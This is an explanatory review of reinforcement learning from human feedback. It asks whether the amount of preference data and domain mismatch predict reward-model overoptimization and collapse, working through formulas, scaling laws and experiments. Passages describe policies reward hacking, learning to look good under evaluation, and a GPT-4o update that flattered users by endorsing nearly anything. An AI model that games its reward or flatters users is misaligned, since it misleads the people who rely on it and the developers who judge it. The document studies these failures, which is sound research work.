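# Reward model data scale and domain mismatch as predictors of collapse in reinforcement learning

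## How training against a reward model works and what counts as collapse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on human judgments and use its scores in place of those judgments. They then adjust the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that its answers score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early model trained this way. Some developers now use judgments from other AI models instead of people, with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

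The reward model's score only approximates quality, so training can raise it without improving the answers. Some runs end up producing flattery or unreadable text. A failed run wastes compute and weeks of work, so it would be useful to predict failure before training starts. Two possible predictors are the amount of preference data behind the reward model and how much that data differs from the policy's prompts and outputs. Whether they predict failure depends a good deal on how it is defined, because researchers use the word "collapse" for at least four different things.

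### Three stages

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts, using 116,722 human-written summaries for this stage. The fine-tuned model is a policy, meaning that it gives each possible summary of a post a probability. Developers usually keep a frozen copy as the reference policy, which they use to measure how far later training has moved the model.

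Good demonstrations are expensive to collect, and for qualities like tone or politeness there may be no single right answer. Comparisons are cheaper because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier for people (and AI judges) to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So in the second stage, annotators see one prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 such comparisons. Their reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number.

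A label that only ranks A above B contains no number, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers A depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. The training loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the next update will push the scores closer together or reverse them. If the annotator chose A, widening the gap to 3 would cut the loss to 0.05.

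Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result of this calculation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. A reward of 6 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and a rising average during a run means only that the policy now writes answers the reward model scores higher than the earlier ones.

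Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This score is the proxy reward. Left alone, the process can carry the policy a long way from anything the reward model has seen, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

maximize: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

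KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's, taken over answers the policy generates. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The KL coefficient β is the penalty subtracted from the reward for each nat.

Liu and colleagues write out the exact solution to this objective. At the optimum, the odds of answer A against answer B equal their odds under the reference policy times e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β at 0.5, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds by about 7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The odds rise by the same factor when the one-point advantage is a mistake by the reward model. Training moves the policy toward this optimum, though real runs generally stop well short of it.

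Developers can optimize against a reward model in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy and adjusts their probabilities according to their rewards, with a clip that limits how much one update can gain from changing those probabilities. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, which makes the updates less noisy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so a group whose answers all score the same provides no learning signal. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates.

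### Four things that get called collapse

Overoptimization is the failure most closely tied to the reward model. Further training still raises the proxy reward, while the quality that people wanted stalls or falls. Measuring this requires a second reward, called the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained proxy reward models on its labels, a setup that later work followed. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward in that experiment first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declined. The 2026 paper adds that the experiment varied the amount of preference data but did not produce an explicit law for its effect, which matters for any attempt at prediction.

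An overoptimized policy can still write fluently. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) say in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the failure rarely looks like total collapse, and that the model instead learns to look good under evaluation. A well-known example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model endorse nearly anything a user told it, including a claim to be both a god and a prophet. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began rolling it back three days later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

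The training objective, as well as the reward model, can affect whether a run collapses. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training that dropped the reference policy and added a bonus for varied output. On Pythia-1B, the run collapsed at the higher of the learning rates used. The researchers then turned the bonus into a penalty, keeping the preference data, optimizer, learning rate and pipeline the same, and the overoptimization stopped. On Pythia-2.8B, the same change gave no stable improvement at any penalty strength they tried. The effect of changing the objective therefore may not carry over to a model about three times the size.

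Most people would take "collapse" to mean degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, strings of nonsense, or answers that never end. A reward model can cause this if it scores such text highly and the KL penalty is weak, but there are plenty of other causes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed runs on small clusters, catalogs runs in which a program checked the answers and there was no learned reward model. Some still produced looping, meaningless text, usually between steps 50 and 150, when a hand-built reward for surface features was combined with a weak KL penalty. Answers also grew much longer without becoming more accurate, because the training loss averaged over tokens in a way that favored long correct answers over short ones. Huang and colleagues describe how many programmers also use the end-of-text token as padding, so the software ignores that token during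 fine-tuning and the model never learns to stop.

A policy can also lose variety, which means it gives almost the same answer every time, although that answer may be good. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across outputs and reaches zero when only one output remains. In Verma's most common pattern, entropy drops from 0.4 to below 0.05 within 20 to 50 steps.

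The objective itself can produce this. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, such as a low β and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum already concentrates on few answers. This follows from the odds formula above. If two answers earn the same reward, their odds stay the same as in the reference policy, so an answer that started out a hundred times rarer than the other stays a hundred times rarer. If one scores slightly higher, a small β makes the policy choose it over the other almost every time. In a toy experiment in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same thing happened with a reward that was never wrong. Across eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs rose from between 0.25 and 0.42 to nearly 1, while entropy fell toward zero.

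Researchers do not agree on the main cause of collapse in large models. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists explanations based on clipping in PPO, network architecture and training dynamics, and proposes another, the build-up of variance over long runs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward, with flawed rewards as a contributing factor. A reward model that strongly favors one style would presumably speed up collapse, but it does not seem to be necessary.

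The fourth kind is numerical failure, where the optimizer breaks down. Large training systems generate answers with one piece of software and compute updates with another. *FP8-RL* (2026) explains that small arithmetic differences between the two make the policy that generates the answers differ from the one used to compute the update, which can destabilize training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that when Qwen3 base models were trained on mathematics, this discrepancy rose sharply at around step 300, just as accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. Smaller updates suppressed the discrepancy. Numerical failure also includes configuration errors. Verma reports that reusing GRPO's clip value of 0.2 in GSPO, a related algorithm that needs a value hundreds of times smaller, ruins the loss on the first step.

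More or better preference data would have done nothing for Verma's clip setting or for the padding token. Data scale and domain mismatch can only be expected to predict failures that pass through the reward model, which means overoptimization and the part of degenerate text that a bad score encourages. That suggests reserving the word "collapse" for the severe end of those failures, where the policy falls below its starting quality or stops producing usable text. A tally that lumps in every crashed run will make both predictors look weaker than they are. (How to tell the kinds apart while a run is under way is a matter of which curves to watch.)

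### Why a good score goes bad

A reward model can rank held-out comparisons well and still give the policy misleading rewards, because training changes the answers it has to score. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observed that reward models tend to be inaccurate on unfamiliar answers, and that optimization moves the policy toward such answers. Wang and colleagues describe the same shift in 2026. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

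A simplified case from Liu and colleagues shows when more data helps a reward model. The score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, such as its length or how often it repeats itself, so fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. For a single feature, each comparison contributes information p(1 − p)d² about its weight, where d is the difference in that feature and p is the predicted probability of the choice. If d is 1 and the choice is close to even, 100 comparisons leave a standard error of 0.2 on the weight, and 10,000 reduce it to 0.02. But if no answer in the data ever repeats itself, d is zero for the repetition feature in every comparison, so even a million such comparisons give no information about its weight, which stays at its initial value.

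Real reward models are probably harder to exploit than this, since pretraining teaches them something about repetitive text. But fitting a reward model to its training data doesn't guarantee that, and a policy can exploit even one feature with the wrong weight during optimization.

A second problem would remain even if the data covered every feature. A reward model is an approximation, and the best approximation for one set of answers is generally not the best for another. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes this problem for a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers. The fit is ideal only until the policy changes, typically after the first step, and from then on training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons. The analysis shows what can happen but does not estimate how much damage results. *Aligning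 LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) provides some evidence that the damage is real. Its method, DIAL, kept adapting the reward model to the policy's current answers during PPO. The policy learned faster than under a frozen reward model and did better on a separate evaluation set.

Data scale is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, and it determines how precisely the model learns the preferences in that data. Domain mismatch is the difference between the prompts and answers in that data and those the reward model must score during the run. The prompts may differ, as when a reward model trained on casual chat has to score answers about tax law, or the prompts may be familiar but the answers come from a model that writes differently. Huang and colleagues saw a mild form of this second kind of mismatch. Their training comparisons covered 47 distinct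 pairings of answer-writing models, while their validation set covered 241, and they attributed the lower validation accuracy to the unfamiliar material.

The cost of preference data can leave teams with too little of it, or with data from the wrong domain. Lambert estimates that collecting it from humans costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and says that many new teams avoid this by using AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has trained. Such a reward model may have learned from many labels, but the labeled answers came from other models. Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on answers from the model being trained or from closely related models.

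Data scale and domain mismatch also differ in how much a team can know about them before the run. The team can know the number of comparisons if whoever built the reward model disclosed it. It can estimate part of the mismatch by comparing the planned prompts, and answers sampled from the starting policy, with those in the reward model's data. It cannot inspect the text the policy will write a thousand steps later, because the run itself produces it. How much this text adds to the mismatch depends on how far the KL penalty lets the policy move from its starting point.

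## How much preference data a reward model needs

Data scale is the easier of the two predictors to test, since a researcher can train the same reward model on more or fewer comparisons and change nothing else. Measuring the outcome is expensive, because someone has to judge the policy's answers at many points during training for every reward model in the experiment. Almost no one can afford human judgments on that scale, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that use a gold reward model in place of human judges.

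### The first measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They sampled pairs of answers from a policy and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons with no human labeling. They set aside 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, so the exact numbers are now dated.

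For the data sweep they fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N. (Some later papers cite this result the wrong way round.)

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size learned almost nothing. After 2,000 comparisons their average loss was 0.686, only slightly below the 0.693 (ln 2) of a model that gives each answer an even chance. Larger models did not get past this point on noticeably less data. Gao and colleagues add that this contradicted some of their other internal findings, so the threshold may be specific to their setup.

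A small dataset also means few training updates, which could explain the poor results just as well as the lack of data. In a test of this explanation, four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons barely moved the loss, to 0.684, and did not change the gold score. Training on 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of updates, lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score, so the reward models needed new comparisons rather than more passes over the same ones.

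The same experiment offers weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through a bigger network or more data. If this is right, the number of comparisons matters only through its effect on validation loss, which a team could measure directly.

### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves describe how the gold reward changes as the policy moves away from its starting point:

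best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to each reward model's results. Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β is how strongly it bends back down. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which shares the letter and was zero in nearly all of these runs.

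The score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1). One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score for best-of-N.

A hypothetical example shows how much β matters. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles the peak's distance and height and quadruples its KL divergence to 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is even more sensitive. Raising α/β from 3 to 4 moves its peak from about 55 nats to about 400.

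The curves also show how far apart overoptimization and collapse are. For best-of-N, the gold reward drops below its starting value at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it does so at d = exp(α/β), about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. In the first invented example, a best-of-N user would need to sample about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach that point. Reinforcement learning has no comparable built-in limit. These figures assume that the curves still hold that far out. The researchers chose the best-of-N form using values of N up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and then confirmed it at 60,000, about 10 nats.

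More data should improve both constants, though the trends were less tidy than those for reward model size. A simplified case in the paper helps show why the constants differ. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the real share of any gain in proxy reward is the gold reward's variance divided by the total variance. When the noise and gold reward have equal variance, half the gain is real. Such noise slows the rise in gold reward but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mostly from answers unlike those the reward model trained on. If they are right, more comparisons of the same kind mainly improve α, while lowering β requires comparisons that cover the answers the policy will move toward.

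### A law for the number of comparisons

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived a formula for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Their main result is a ceiling on the gold reward that any policy can gain over the reference policy:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible answers. In the model, all prompts share one large stock of answers, each with its own normally distributed gold reward, and a random fraction p of them is suitable for a given prompt. When p is large, a comparison made for one prompt often helps with another, so p is a rough proxy for how well preference data carries over between prompts.

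The formula combines two ceilings, and whichever is lower applies. The first comes from the KL budget. The reference policy chooses answers without knowing their rewards, so the reward of its choice is an ordinary draw with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The trained policy differs from it only in which answer it chooses, and the KL divergence between the two is at most K. A standard inequality limits how much any average can shift between two distributions that close together. Applied to the reward, multiplied by an arbitrary positive number t, it gives

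t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t leaves K/t + tσ²/2 on the right. This bound holds for every t and is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). The gold reward can therefore grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, however good the reward model is.

The data sets the second ceiling. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M. They give no information about any other answer, whose expected reward stays at the average. For a given prompt, around 2pM of the covered answers are suitable, and the policy can do no better than to pick the best of those. Call the gain from that ideal pick Z. The exponential of the largest of several numbers is never more than the sum of their exponentials, and so

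average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the gain is at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

Returns diminish quickly because more comparisons let the policy choose from a longer list of answers whose quality is known, and lengthening an already long list does little to improve its best entry. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2.

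Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. A policy that follows this ranking comes within a constant factor of the ceiling, and the factor approaches √2 when both the budget and the data are large. Both this result and the ceiling itself hold regardless of how the reward model learns from the comparisons. They also hold when labels are noisy, in which case the ranking uses each answer's share of wins and the errors average out as the set grows. But the comparisons and the reference policy were chosen to make the proof work, so a policy trained on an ordinary dataset may fall well short of the ceiling.

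The construction also doesn't produce overoptimization. Its proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy with a higher expected proxy reward also has a higher expected gold reward. Past a certain KL divergence, the upper bound on gold reward levels off rather than falling. The theory therefore limits how high the gold reward can peak, but it can't predict collapse because it doesn't account for the decline after the peak.

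### How well the law holds up

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron series supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, they sampled 600 answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy and paired them into 300 comparisons, for a total of 300,000. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick one of N answers to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any N.

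The peak rose in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, a fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation between reward models, compared with 80.3% for a fit in √M and 57.1% for one in M. The pattern held with added noise that changed a third of the labels, though the fits then explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation. It also held when the sampled answers were reweighted by their proxy reward, which imitates the outcome of training with a KL penalty. The theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards, but the real ones were somewhat skewed, so the shape seems fairly robust.

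In practical terms the growth is very slow. The experiment's largest dataset was 500 times the size of its smallest, and over that range √(ln M) goes from 2.53 to 3.55:

| Comparisons (M) | Prompts | Training updates | √(ln M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 1 | 2.53 |
| 4,800 | 16 | 8 | 2.91 |
| 38,400 | 128 | 64 | 3.25 |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 3.55 |

If the law continued to hold, a second rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

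The table also shows that the researchers increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts. A reward model trained on two prompts and tested on 128 unfamiliar ones lacks variety as much as volume, and the experiment's main weakness is that it can't separate the two. The number of training updates also rises with the amount of data, and at 600 comparisons the model gets a single update, so it is barely trained. The 2022 study controlled for this by repeating its data, but this one did not. Some of the rise from left to right on the published curves may therefore come from training the reward model for more updates.

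The exact form of the law is also less certain than the fits suggest. Plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √(ln M). The two forms are hard to tell apart because, over this range, a graph of √(ln M) against ln M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests do favor the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels are noiseless. The choice of form makes little difference to someone deciding how much data to buy. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of the rise already seen if the law follows √(ln M), and 74% if it follows ln M.

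The experiment also didn't test the formula's numerical predictions. Choosing among 8,192 answers uses about 8 nats of KL divergence. Under the formula, data is the tighter limit across the whole range only if p is below about 0.005, and nobody measured p. Each fit had two free constants, so a good fit confirms the curve's shape but is weak evidence for its height.

The lack of policy training is a more serious gap for predicting collapse. The proxy could only choose among answers from the starting policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of selection, called best-of-N, with PPO on four reasoning benchmarks and found that PPO produced much smaller gains. Training also produces answers that the starting policy would almost never write, which this kind of test cannot cover.

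Some evidence from trained policies points in the same direction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied training in rounds, with new comparisons and a new reward model in each round. Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round limited overoptimization better than using only the newest comparisons or a sample from each round. The advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats, far beyond the range of best-of-N, although the same number of nats does not represent the same amount of optimization in training as in selection. Here too, the pooled set was both larger and more varied, since it contained answers from several versions of the policy.

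### More prompts or more answers

A team with a fixed labeling budget has to choose between many prompts with a few answers each and fewer prompts with many answers. Hou and colleagues tested this for mathematics, using about 11,000 questions. In one series, they used all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set. The smallest dataset in each series held about 55,000 solutions, which makes the comparison fair.

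Among datasets of the same size, those with more questions produced better reward models at every size tested. Each reward model was tested by having it pick the best of 4 or the best of 64 solutions to new problems, and the advantage was larger with 64. This fits the idea that variety protects against optimization, since picking from more solutions optimizes harder against the reward model. However, the labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not hold for matters of taste.

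Covering a wider range of subjects, another kind of variety, appears to help little. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned votes on internet forums into comparisons, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. A reward model trained only on the mathematics board of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained on the whole network. On a test of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the two scored 62.9% and 62.8%. The source of the votes made a larger difference. With 800,000 comparisons from each site, a model trained on StackExchange scored 76.7% on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, while one trained on Reddit scored 59.5%.

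These findings are compatible. A mathematics board covers one subject but has an enormous number of distinct questions. The harm seems to come from repeating the same few questions, as happens at the small end of the September 2026 experiment. Benchmark accuracy can't show whether a narrow reward model would remain reliable over a long training run on other subjects.

Extra answers per prompt are useful because they let researchers choose which two to compare. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model during training. With this method, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) paired the best and worst of five sampled answers instead of the best and worst of two, and a Llama model's win rate rose from 32.6% to 47.9%. With many more samples, pairing the best answer with the worst worked less well than less extreme pairings. These results concern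 the policy's own training data, so they may not apply to reward models.

### Datasets of millions

Public preference datasets are now far larger than any used in these experiments, and results from them show that label quality can matter more than quantity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million after checking them. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small, good starting set gave no improvement, while adding checked ones kept improving results. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 comparisons from the checked mixture had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

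Human annotators first labeled a small set under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled more comparisons, using the most similar human-labeled examples as a guide. The process focused on cases like those the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million comparisons, automatic filters checked the rest.

Human effort accounted for much of the benefit. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, which could easily be chance, while human filtering added 2.3. The gain also depended on how the annotators worked. Showing them only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while the full protocol raised it by 3.2. The project also swapped the preferred answer in comparisons it had discarded and returned them to the dataset. This raised the 8-billion-parameter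 model's average from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the discarded labels must have been backwards.

Wrong labels do more harm here than the September 2026 experiment suggests. The noise in that experiment was random and fell mostly on close calls, where it averages out. Mistakes in public datasets probably follow patterns, such as a preference for longer answers, and a reward model trained on more data with the same bias only learns the bias more precisely.

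More preference data can reduce some biases in reward models, as Wang, Lin and colleagues found when they trained on 15 million StackExchange comparisons. Early in training, their models favored longer answers, with 82% accuracy when the preferred answer was the longer one and only 57% when it was shorter. The first figure then stayed roughly steady, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Losses also kept falling on tests with deliberately misleading answers, such as well-written ones that contain factual errors or ignore the question. A policy learns to exploit similar mistakes in a reward model, so this is some of the better evidence that more data helps with overoptimization in particular.

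The effect of more preference data depended on the type of test and the size of the model. On questions with definite answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on every test. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests but got worse on harder ones in science and programming, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalize on any of them. No model improved on tests of subjective preference as the data grew. The researchers suspect the cause is a difference in taste, since StackExchange voters value brevity more than the people and AI judges behind those tests do.

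That explanation seems more likely than a general limit on learning subjective preferences. A model trained on fifteen million votes from one community learns that community's preferences very thoroughly. The Skywork reward model, whose data came from a much wider range of sources, reached 77.3% on votes from Chatbot Arena, where no earlier open model in the comparison had passed 64.2%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the forum-trained models on ordinary preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The earlier forum training helped most with the smallest dataset. On a programming test, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 8.6 points with 7,000 comparisons, 2.9 with 100,000 and 1.3 with 800,000. Forum training can therefore partly make up for a shortage of preference data. In a full training run with GRPO, reward models built this way improved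 results on the company's internal evaluations by 4% to 8%.

In the same experiments, dataset size alone did not reliably predict how well a reward model scored. Without the forum training, the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 87.8% on a mathematics test after the largest dataset and 72.8% after the smallest. On a harmlessness test, however, it scored 60.5% after the largest and 69.4% after the smallest. The three datasets also differ in much more than size.

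The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of reward model. *CDRRM* (2026) trained one model to write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the answers to a given prompt, and another to apply it. The second model stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, even when given 20,000. For the rubric writer, going from 1,000 examples to 12,000 raised the average score only from 85.6 to 86.0. Presumably the pretrained models already know much of what they would otherwise have to learn from the comparisons. These results measure accuracy, not how well such a reward model works once a policy starts training against it.

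No single number of comparisons makes a run safe. A conventional reward model trained on only a couple of thousand comparisons is probably poor, and a team using it should expect trouble. Increasing the data to tens of thousands of comparisons, spread over many prompts, should bring a real improvement. In the hundreds of thousands and above, the total alone predicts much less, so it helps to know how many distinct prompts the data covers and who checked the labels.

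### Prompts for the policy are a separate quantity

In papers about "data scaling", the data is sometimes the set of prompts used to train the policy rather than the preference data. The reward model isn't trained on these prompts, so adding more of them cannot make its scores more accurate.

Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts and saw the reward climb throughout, while results on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then leveled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise found that adding prompts did not necessarily improve the policy. The researchers inspected answers with unusually high scores and found that many exploited the reward model and were worse than the reference answers they had outscored. Choosing prompts with low initial scores worked better, because the reward model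 was harder to exploit on those prompts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cut the number of prompts instead. Their policy solved mathematics problems, and a smaller language model judged whether the solutions were correct. With only 20% of the problems, the reward on the training problems rose faster and accuracy on new problems suffered. The judge was the same in both runs, so the amount of data used to train it can't explain the difference, and this result shouldn't be grouped with the 2022 one.

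Their explanation also differs from the one for reward model data. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill has to be learned problem by problem. If so, even a small number of prompts can be enough for a policy to learn a trick that works across problems, and more prompts would slow that learning without removing the judge's weakness.

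## How domain mismatch magnifies reward model error

Domain mismatch has two parts. Prompt shift is the difference between the prompts in the RL run and those in the reward model's labeled data, and it stays the same throughout the run. Answer shift is the difference between the policy's answers and the labeled ones, and it usually grows as training changes the policy.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the trained policy's answers. The gap's size depends on the errors the reward model already makes and on how much more often they come up in the run than in the training distribution.

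### A bound on the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived an upper limit that combines these two quantities:

|average error in the run| ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the labeled data)

C ≤ C_prompt × C_pol

The error on an answer is the reward model's score minus the true reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error over prompts and answers like those in the labeled data. C is a multiplier for domain mismatch.

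The proof rewrites an average over the run as a weighted average over the labeled data, a step that statisticians call a change of measure. Suppose the labeled data is 90% chat and 10% code, and the run is half of each. Chat then has 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times the share it had in the labeled data, and code has 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Multiplying every chat error by 0.56 and every code error by 5, then averaging over the labeled data, gives exactly the average error in the run. In general, the weight w of a prompt and answer is their probability in the run divided by their probability in the labeled data:

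average error in the run = average of (w × error) over the labeled data

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

|average error in the run| ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of error²)

The first square root is C. The weights always average 1, so C equals 1 if the run matches the labeled data exactly and exceeds 1 otherwise. Because the formula squares the weights, material that is common in the run but rare in the labeled data raises C the most.

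Each weight is a ratio for the prompt times a ratio for the answer given that prompt. C_prompt is the root-mean-square of the prompt ratio, which depends only on the two sets of prompts. The answer ratio is the policy's probability for an answer divided by its probability under the model that wrote the labeled answers. C_pol is the root-mean-square of this ratio for the prompt where that value is largest, so C is at most C_prompt times C_pol.

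### How fast the bound grows

For the mixture above, C_prompt is √(0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5²) = 1.67. If only 1% of the labeled data were code, the ratio for code would be 50 and C_prompt would be about 5.0.

Best-of-N is a convenient example of answer shift because its effect on the probabilities can be calculated exactly. If an answer outscores a fraction u of the starting policy's answers, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N·u^(N−1). When N is 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The square of this multiplier, averaged over all values of u, is N²/(2N − 1). If the starting policy wrote the labeled answers, C_pol is the square root of that average, √(256/31), or about 2.87. The KL divergence is only 1.84 nats.

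The table combines these factors with a root-mean-square error of 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration:

| Code in labeled data | Selection | KL (nats) | C_prompt | C_pol | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 0.24 |
| 1% | Best of 16 | 1.84 | 5.03 | 2.87 | 0.72 |
| 10% | Best of 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.67 | 22.4 | 1.86 |
| 1% | Best of 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.03 | 22.4 | 5.62 |

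Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1, and the last two bounds carry no information.

Reinforcement learning also reaches this point quickly. C_pol is at least e^(KL/2), because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. With perfectly matched prompts and the same error of 0.05, the bound therefore passes 1 before the KL divergence reaches 6 nats. In the experiments on repeated rounds of training described earlier, the KL divergence reached as much as 200 nats.

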